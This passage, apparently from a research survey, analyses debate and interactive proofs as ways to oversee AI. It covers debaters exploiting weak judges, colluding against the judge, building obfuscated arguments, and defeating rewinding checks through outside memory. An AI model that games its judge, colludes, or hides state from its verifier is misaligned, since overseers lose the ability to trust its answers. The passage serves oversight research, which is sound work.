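Selection alone has a similar effect. Zhou generated 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and selected the ones the judge preferred. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the actual pass rate by 20 percentage points for a single program and by 59 for the best of 16. The selected programs passed their tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% without selection. On a debate payoff scale from −1 to 1, a 59-point gap would be an average overestimate of almost 1.2.

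None of these experiments had a challenger. Arcadia Alignment tested what a challenger adds, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and a weaker model as the judge. When the judge alone selected programs, the proposer's win rate rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a round of criticism largely removed this effect. But on a set of visual puzzles, letting the judge alone select raised accuracy by about 20 points, so optimising against a weak judge is not always harmful. The study covered only 28 questions, chosen mainly because the proposer found them difficult.

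Kenton and colleagues provide the strongest evidence from training. They measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Without a challenger, the correlation fell steadily during training, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a challenger, the correlation remained stable for much longer.

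They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With one criticism, its correlation with the truth declined faster than the standard judge's had. Adding a rebuttal slowed the decline to about the standard judge's rate, though from a lower starting point, and the proposer became nearly as accurate.

A judge's error rate on single answers may not carry over to debates. Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in the pairs of models where it helped. In the other pairs, the judges checked less themselves when a critic took part. One of these judges checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

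These results suggest that a good challenger can slow the growth of average error. They don't give a value of ε for the transfer result, because no experiment measured the worst error over all possible transcripts. The nearest substitute would be to train an adversary to find large disagreements between the learned judge and careful humans, but this would give only a lower bound on ε.

### Remedies and the bounds they support

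The simplest remedy is to use an ensemble of judges and accept an answer only if all of them accept it. Zhou tested this on the mathematics answers from before and after self-play, with judges from three model families and two larger Qwen models.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
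| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

The ensemble was stricter than any of its members, but it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers after self-play. All three judges accepted 581 of these answers, whereas they would have all accepted about 497 if their errors had been independent. Training directly against the ensemble raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and a judge that took no part in the training also accepted many more.

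If two judges' scores for the same outcome differ by 0.4, at least one must be wrong by 0.2 or more. But both judges can agree and still be wrong, so an ensemble gives no uniform bound on their error unless something else rules out shared mistakes.

Making the judge's scores more pessimistic by subtracting a fixed safety margin cannot change which strategy looks best. The proof of the transfer result shows that if the judge overrates the searching debater by at most *a* on any transcript and underrates it by at most *b*, the search can lower that debater's true payoff by at most *a* + *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.05, subtracting 0.05 from every score changes them to 0 and 0.10, so the bound is still 0.10.

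Subtracting a margin that grows with the judge's uncertainty can help. Suppose the judge's scores are reliably within 0.02 of the true payoff on familiar transcripts and within 0.50 on strange ones, and the developer subtracts those amounts. The search then no longer benefits from steering into strange transcripts. If no opponent can force the blueprint into them, the loss is at most 0.04. Otherwise, the scores may understate the blueprint's guaranteed payoff by as much as 1, and the search may give up that much. The margins must also hold on every transcript, which disagreement within an ensemble cannot guarantee.

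People can label a random sample of the transcripts that the search has produced. If they find no serious misjudgement in 1,000 of them, the error rate for that debater against that opponent is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That rate is much more relevant than one from ordinary debates, but a different opponent or a retrained judge requires a new sample.

Small samples are especially risky if the developer also uses them to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic process that tuned a judge on ten labelled cases and fitted it to those cases rather than to human judgement in general. Six rounds of refining another judge's instructions, measured against expert labels for 54 software repositories, did not solve the problem either.

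Labels could support a uniform bound if people labelled every possible transcript. The earlier toy debate, with four turns and 20 prepared statements, had 160,000 transcripts, so 160,000 labels are enough if each transcript has one clear human verdict. If people disagree and the intended payoff is their average verdict, the simplest sampling bound that Areyan Viqueria and colleagues use would require about 12,500 verdicts per transcript, or two billion in total, to be 95% confident that every estimated average is within 0.05 of the true one. They reduce the number of verdicts needed by no longer sampling a payoff once its estimate is precise enough, but no sampling plan can cover every possible transcript when debaters write free text.

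One judge could guide the search while a separate judge decides the debate. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the first judge's mistakes lead the search to a misjudged transcript 63% of the time. If the second judge's errors are independent, the second judge makes the same mistake in about 0.06% of all debates. If the second judge shares half of the first judge's errors, this rises to 32%. Zhou's results suggest that shared errors are common.

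A second judge also adds a gap to the safety proof. The search is safe under the first judge's scores, so the developer must bound the difference between those scores and the final verdict. The second judge is mainly useful for auditing, because scores that played no part in the selection are a less biased measure of what the search has chosen.

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the proposer's. On 128 problems, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt told it to recompute the answer but did not make it commit first. Having the judge solve the problem without seeing the proposer's answer worked about as well, and the acceptance rate stayed near 1% even after self-play.

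Solving the problem blind does support a bound over all transcripts if the judge accepts only answers that match its own. The judge can then accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so its chance of error on a question is at most its chance of solving that question incorrectly, however many messages the proposer tries. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems. A wrong verdict counts as an error of 2, so the average error is at most 0.07 · 2 = 0.14. The transfer proof also works when ε varies by question and is averaged over questions, which gives a maximum loss of 0.28 when the truth is the intended payoff.

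But a judge that can solve the question doesn't need the debate. Answering first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points for the smallest judge in the programming test, which usually got the problems wrong. When a question is beyond the judge's ability, the useful version of answering first would be to split the argument into steps that the judge can solve independently. Running code or checking a formal proof could serve the same purpose where the task allows it.

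### A judge that changes

Developers often train judges as well as debaters. Anthropic (2023) described a debate programme that trains the judge with a fixed population of debaters on questions with known answers. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives a reason for such training, which is that an earlier AI judge believed a model about 90% of the time when it argued alone. The follow-up experiments in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used a judge trained to give calibrated probabilities.

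Safe search requires the judge to stay fixed from when the opt-out payoffs are calculated until the gadget is solved. In the earlier example, the proposer fakes one of 20 sources and the challenger can check only 19. If a retrained judge adds 0.05 to every score for the proposer, the challenger's optimal strategy is still to check all but one source, chosen at random. But the proposer's expected payoff is now 0.05 at every entrance, while the old opt-out payoffs are still 0. As before, an error of 0.05 at each entrance lets the gadget accept a challenger that always skips source 7, and the proposer can then earn 1 instead of 0.05.

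Recalculating the opt-out payoffs with the new judge fixes this. The blueprint can come from training with a different judge, because the theorem accepts any blueprint. But if a debater searches several times and the judge changes each time, the losses can add up. The total loss from three searches could reach 0.30 if each uses a different judge within 0.05 of the intended payoff, but would be at most 0.10 if all three use one such judge.

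Freezing the judge's weights satisfies this premise but does not keep its error small. Kenton and colleagues used a fixed judge, and it still became less accurate in the runs without a challenger because the transcripts it read had changed.

### When both debaters can gain

The safety proof also requires zero-sum rewards, and one-sided penalties, such as those for exceeding a word limit, make the rewards slightly non-zero-sum. If such a penalty can reduce the challenger's payoff by up to 0.1, a search that considers only the proposer's payoff may overrate the challenger's position by up to 0.1. By the *a* + *b* rule, the challenger can lose at most 0.1 as a result.

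The challenger can avoid even this loss by including the penalty in its own payoff and preparing for an opponent that tries to minimize that payoff. The game it solves is then zero-sum by construction, so the original proof applies. The strategy may be too cautious, since the real proposer may have other aims, but the challenger's worst case is still no worse than under the blueprint.

This does not protect the judge if both debaters can gain at its expense. Elasky and colleagues let the critic either agree or disagree with the proposer, and both debaters can win or lose. Suppose a developer trained debaters under such rules, with a payoff of 1 for each debater whose position the judge accepts and −1 for each whose position it rejects. If the proposer gives a wrong answer and the challenger objects, the challenger persuades the judge 80% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.6 and the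 proposer's is −0.6. If the challenger agrees, the judge accepts the answer and both receive 1. A search would therefore switch the challenger from objecting to agreeing. The change is safe for the challenger because it raises its guaranteed payoff from 0.6 to 1, but the judge now accepts the wrong answer every time.

*Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Ling and Fang, 2022) extends safe search to games where players can gain together. It adds a mediator, who privately recommends a move to each player at each decision. The recommendations form an equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by ignoring one. The blueprint is a complete plan of recommendations, and the mediator recomputes the plan for whichever subgame the players reach.

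Exploitability here means what a player could gain by ignoring a recommendation. Ling and Fang call a new plan safe if, for every recommendation, this gain is either zero or no larger than under the blueprint. A plan is fully safe if the players' combined payoff is also no lower. To achieve this, the mediator sets limits at each entrance: a lower limit on what an obedient player earns and an upper limit on what a disobedient one earns. These limits work similarly to opt-out payoffs, but they apply to both players. The blueprint always meets them, so a solution exists.

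They tested the method on small versions of Battleship in which losing a ship lowers a player's payoff more than sinking one raises it, so both players benefit when fewer ships sink. In a game with six squares and three rounds of firing, a fully safe search raised the players' combined payoff by 0.167 over all 36 subgames, compared with a blueprint that fired at random. Each search took no more than ten seconds.

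In a debate, a collusive plan could satisfy the same guarantee. In the example of the wrong answer, suppose a mediator's blueprint recommends that the challenger object, although the challenger could gain 0.4 by agreeing. A new plan that recommends agreement reduces this gain to zero and raises the debaters' combined payoff from 0 to 2. The proposer has no reason to deviate either, since it receives the highest possible payoff. The new plan is therefore fully safe by Ling and Fang's definition, although it makes the judge's verdict worse.

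The mediator could instead maximise the judge's accuracy subject to the same limits, but it would need to know the correct verdict for each transcript. The method also assumes perfect recall and no chance moves, so it does not cover debates with cross-examined copies or randomly assigned private evidence. Ordinary debates have no mediator, though two copies of one model might coordinate through habits they learned together.

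Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive to collude. Kenton and colleagues saw that such rewards also strongly shape behaviour. Their default prompt told the challenger to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws. The challenger often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a challenger prompted to argue against every solution.

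## From a no-worse guarantee to correct answers

If all six premises of the guarantee held and the judge scored every transcript as a careful human would, a debater could search during a debate without becoming easier to beat. But an overseer wants the true answer to win, and the guarantee applies equally to a debater arguing for a false one.

### Search on both sides

In a hypothetical debate, an honest debater argues for the true answer and a dishonest debater argues for a false one. Each can play either its blueprint strategy or the one a safe search would find. The honest debater wins at the following rates.

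| | Dishonest debater plays its blueprint | Dishonest debater searches |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater plays its blueprint | 70% | 40% |
| Honest debater searches | 65% | 55% |

If only the honest debater searches, its worst-case win rate rises from 40% to 55%, but its win rate against the current opponent falls from 70% to 65%. The dishonest debater's search is also safe, since it raises that debater's worst case from 30% to 45%. If both search, the true answer wins 55% of the time, down from 70% when neither searches, even though each search is safe. This is an equilibrium, because neither debater can gain by going back to its blueprint.

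With different numbers, the true answer would have gained. When both sides play optimally, the value of the game determines how often the honest debater wins. Search cannot change that value, which depends on the rules and the judge.

The overseer can't let only the honest debater search, because it doesn't know which debater is honest. Reserving search for the challenger doesn't help either, because it can make verdicts less accurate. Suppose the proposer is right on 70% of questions, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones, so 81% of verdicts are correct. Suppose search then makes the challenger more persuasive against both right and wrong answers, so the judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers but accepts only 75% of the right ones. The challenger's win rate rises from 25% to 41.5%, but the share of correct verdicts falls to 76.5%.

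### Obfuscated arguments

The RSA-2048 example showed that a dishonest debater can build an argument that everyone knows is flawed, even though nobody can find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

They describe a version with several rounds. A number *x* is the product of two large random primes, and the proposer claims that *x* is prime. Both debaters know this is false from the Miller–Rabin test, a fast procedure that doesn't reveal the factors. The proposer splits the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. When the challenger picks an interval, the proposer splits it again and repeats the claim.

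Suppose there are 1,000 intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor, and the debate ends after the challenger's choice. The challenger has a winning reply worth +1, and an exact search would find it by factoring *x*. A search that can't factor *x* can't distinguish between the 1,000 replies, so each has an expected value of 0.001 · 1 − 0.999 · 1 = −0.998. Picking any of them does no worse than a blueprint that guesses, so the guarantee holds even though the challenger loses 999 debates in 1,000.

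More rounds also make training harder. With five rounds of ten intervals each, a challenger that guesses reaches the flaw once in 100,000 debates, so it almost never receives a reward for being right.

Doubly-efficient debate, from an earlier paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids the problem by removing the recursion. An honest debater then needs only a feasible amount of computation to win, but the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check at any point. For a large software change, that means documenting how and why every part of the code works.

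### Prover-estimator debate

The newer protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the recursion but gives the challenger an easier task. The challenger estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of finding the flaw. In this protocol, the proposer is called the prover and the challenger is called the estimator.

1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the correct answer is yes.
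2. The protocol draws an answer at random with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives a small reward.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, about right or too low. It then breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims.
5. The protocol draws a set of answers from this distribution and works out what they imply for the claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
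6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim as the new claim. Stakes grow by a factor ρ from each round to the next.
7. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim directly.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. In the example with ten intervals, the estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. This agrees with its earlier statement that *x* is certainly not prime. The prover can gain only by pointing to a subclaim for which 10% is the wrong probability, and it doesn't know which one that is.

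ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *e*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ*e*. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a different subclaim could be wrong each time, and the error probabilities would then add up. A conclusion that rests on a majority of studies is more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The majority reverses only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4.

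An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim, as above.

The corrected theorem has two parts, in which *d* is the depth of the decomposition.

**Completeness.** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any estimator, however powerful.

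**Soundness.** For every prover there is an estimator, with computation not much greater than the prover's, that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator gets larger.

Completeness holds because the stakes grow. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 5, suppose the estimator misstates the probability of the main claim by 0.5. It gains 0.5/64 ≈ 0.008 in step 2. To stay consistent, it must also misstate some subclaim by at least 0.25, then a smaller claim by at least 0.125, and so on. Each error is half the size of the one before, but the stakes have doubled. When the estimator returns to the truth or reaches the human verdict, it loses 0.5/32 ≈ 0.016, for a net loss of about 0.008.

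Soundness doesn't require stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments. A correct mathematical proof may lose if every step is essential, because the estimator can spread a little doubt over many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such arguments with formal proof software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

No one could directly train the estimator in the soundness proof, because the proof builds it by gradient descent and every step needs the true answers. The bound on its size also contains the factor 2^(3*q*)/η², which is about 4 × 10¹⁴ for ten subclaims and η = 0.0016. A trained estimator might be far smaller.

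### How precise the equilibrium must be

A corollary connects these payoffs to training. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, responds to it. In an α-approximate equilibrium, the follower's payoff is within α of the best it could get against every strategy the leader might choose, and the leader's payoff is within α of the best it could get given those responses.

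Let the prover lead, and let its argument be both answerable and ρ-stable on at least a share 1 − ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions. If

α < ε/ρ^(*d*+1),

then in every α-approximate equilibrium the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

With ε = 0.1, ρ = 2 and *d* = 5, α must be below 0.1/64 ≈ 0.0016. Even then, the corollary guarantees only that more than half of the answers are correct. Higher accuracy, deeper arguments and less stable arguments all require more precision.

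| Correct answers promised | ρ | *d* | α must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 2 | 5 | 0.0016 |
| More than 90% | 2 | 5 | 0.00031 |
| More than 90% | 2 | 10 | 0.0000098 |
| More than 90% | 4 | 5 | 0.0000049 |

The required α is so small because the payoff guaranteed to an honest prover is so small. In the first row it is only 1/64 ≈ 0.016, although up to a full point is at stake in the last round. By the earlier transfer result, a learned judge that is off by 0.05 could lower a debater's payoff by 0.10, which is 64 times the permitted α.

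A no-worse guarantee does give the overseer something in this protocol. Let *g* be the prover's payoff against the estimator that does best against it. Rearranging the soundness bound gives

share of correct answers ≥ ρ^(*d*+1) · (*g* − η).

If the prover's blueprint has *g* = 0.015 and η is 0.001, at least 64 · 0.014 ≈ 90% of its answers are correct. A safe search cannot lower *g*, so this minimum still applies afterwards, provided the searching prover is in the class the theorem covers. Ordinary debate has no theorem that turns a guaranteed payoff into a share of correct answers.

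But the developer has to know *g*, and a trained estimator gives only an upper bound on it. If the prover averages 0.015 against that estimator while its true worst case is 0.005, the minimum is 26% instead of 90%. If the worst case is 0, there is no minimum at all. Even measuring that average with a standard error of 0.001 takes a million debates if payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. A guarantee that search does no worse than an unknown *g* therefore can't establish that the prover is within 0.0016 of the best achievable payoff.

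### Why the leader and the follower need different things

For the prover, low exploitability is close to what the corollary requires, because a leader's payoff depends on how well the best follower does against it. The estimator, however, has to do nearly as well as possible against the particular prover it faces, and a strategy that is safe against every prover may fall far short of that.

In the flaw debate, for example, the equilibrium challenger earns 0.1875 less against the blueprint proposer than a challenger that always names step 1. As a follower, it falls short of its best response by 120 times the 0.0016 in the first row of the table.

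So an estimator facing a fixed prover should use unsafe solving, since the prover can't adapt to exploit it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best response. If the prover later starts searching during debates, its strategy will differ from the one the estimator learned to respond to.

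This setting differs from that of the gadget theorem in two other ways. The theorem allows any opponent, whereas the corollary limits estimators to a certain size and lets them consult the prover's strategy as they compute. A best response assembled from the best replies at each entrance may not fit within that limit. In the last round, the prover must give evidence without seeing the rest of the debate. This keeps its evidence consistent across debates, but it also means the prover lacks the perfect recall that the safety proof assumes.

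### Whether repeated search closes the gap

A debater could update its blueprint with each search result and then search again, which is the first safeguard Zhang and Sandholm propose. But the current blueprint always remains an acceptable solution, so repeated searches can stop improving it long before it reaches equilibrium.

In the flaw debate, Maxmargin stops improving after one step, at probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8. To do better at both entrances, the challenger would have to raise both probabilities, but they already add up to 1, so all later searches return the same strategy.

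Reach-maxmargin does better because it takes gifts into account. After the first search, each further search halves the distance to the optimal strategy.

| Searches completed | Exploitability with maxmargin | With reach-maxmargin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.375 | 0.00098 |

Nine searches bring exploitability below 0.0016. This works because resting ends the debate and its payoff is exact. The rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock makes no progress with either method, because all of its opponent's choices lead into the same subgame and there is no outside payoff to count as a gift. Whether repetition reaches equilibrium therefore depends on the game and the method, and a developer who can't measure exploitability can't tell whether repeated searches have reached equilibrium or stopped improving before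 it.

Some programs avoid this by training with search from the beginning. Noam Brown, Bakhtin, Lerer and Gong introduced ReBeL in 2020, and Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues published Student of Games in 2023. Both solve subgames during self-play, train a value network on the solutions, and use that network in the next round of searches. The network learns to predict equilibrium values instead of what an opponent could get against an old blueprint, so the blueprint's mistakes no longer limit the result.

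ReBeL's convergence proof covers two-player zero-sum games and assumes that the value network becomes accurate for every situation that play can reach. A situation includes a probability for each private hand a player might hold. The solver's error shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 10,000 times as many iterations. Student of Games approaches perfect play as its computation and the capacity of its network grow.

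A fully public debate has no private information to track, but the network would have to be accurate on every transcript an opponent could bring about. KataGo, which also learned from its own searches, did not meet that condition. A proof of convergence in the limit doesn't establish how far a particular trained debater is from equilibrium.

### Proofs that need no truthful debater

All the debate theorems assume that somebody has a reason to argue for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops that assumption by removing the second debater. It uses interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover. The prover claims to have carried out a known procedure that relies on many human judgements, such as checking every passage of a long contract.

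No efficient method can verify every such procedure, because when the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the procedure to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if up to a fraction *f* of the judgements are wrong. Their most efficient protocol for robust procedures works as follows.

1. The prover carries out the procedure and records every question and answer.
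2. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic protocol, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/*f* entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the human.

If at most a fraction *f* of the answers are false, robustness means the result is still correct. If more are false, the random checks will probably catch one. With *f* = 1%, the verifier makes 200 checks, and a cheating prover passes all of them at most 13.5% of the time. The number of checks is the same whether the full procedure takes ten thousand judgements or ten million. The theorem bounds the total chance of accepting a false result at one half, and twenty successive runs reduce that to about one in a million.

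This bound holds only for provers with feasible amounts of computation, because a powerful enough prover could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that withstand provers with unlimited computation, but these need more rounds and more work from the verifier. If the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a single check is enough and the procedure need not be robust, though it is unclear how often human judgement would have this structure.

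*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with rewinding, which is easy to do to an AI model. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next question. The prover cannot adapt one answer to another because it has no memory of the other questions. Cross-examination in debate uses saved copies for much the same reason. The proof fails if the prover can keep information somewhere the verifier does not restore, so an AI agent with access to an outside file could defeat the method.

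The verifier needs on the order of 1/*f* checks, up to logarithmic factors. It reads the description of the procedure once in advance, and the work it does for each later input hardly depends on how long the procedure is. A cheating prover succeeds at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computation, and repetition lowers this further.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on a task based on the original debate experiment with handwritten digits. A classifier takes six pixels of an image and predicts whether they match a given digit. The procedure runs it on many random sets of six pixels and takes a majority vote. With 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million votes, the verifier needed only about 80 checks to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to 2⁻⁴⁰. It ran in 12% of the time needed to count all the votes directly, but the prover took about 60 times as long as direct counting.

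The votes in this test must have been lopsided, because about 76 random checks (the median over all sizes) can achieve an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ only if changing the result requires false answers in roughly three votes out of ten. A procedure that tolerates errors in only 1% of its judgements would need about 2,760 checks to achieve the same error. The proof also establishes only that the prover counted the classifier's votes correctly, so if most of the votes are wrong, it certifies the wrong digit.

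These methods give the overseer a known bound on how often a cheating prover succeeds, which safe subgame solving cannot provide. The bound holds however long the prover searches within the stated limits on its computation and memory. But the verifier must have a description of the procedure, and Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that people do not know how to carry out. Robustness also excludes arguments in which a single hidden flaw can change the conclusion, such as one that requires 1,000 subclaims to all be true.

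*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes a way to handle procedures that are not robust. Whoever supplies a judgement also signs it digitally, so the prover can't invent answers, and the verifier can confirm where each one came from without asking again. The method requires a signer who keeps the signing key private and signs only genuine answers, but it doesn't require an honest opponent or a robust procedure.
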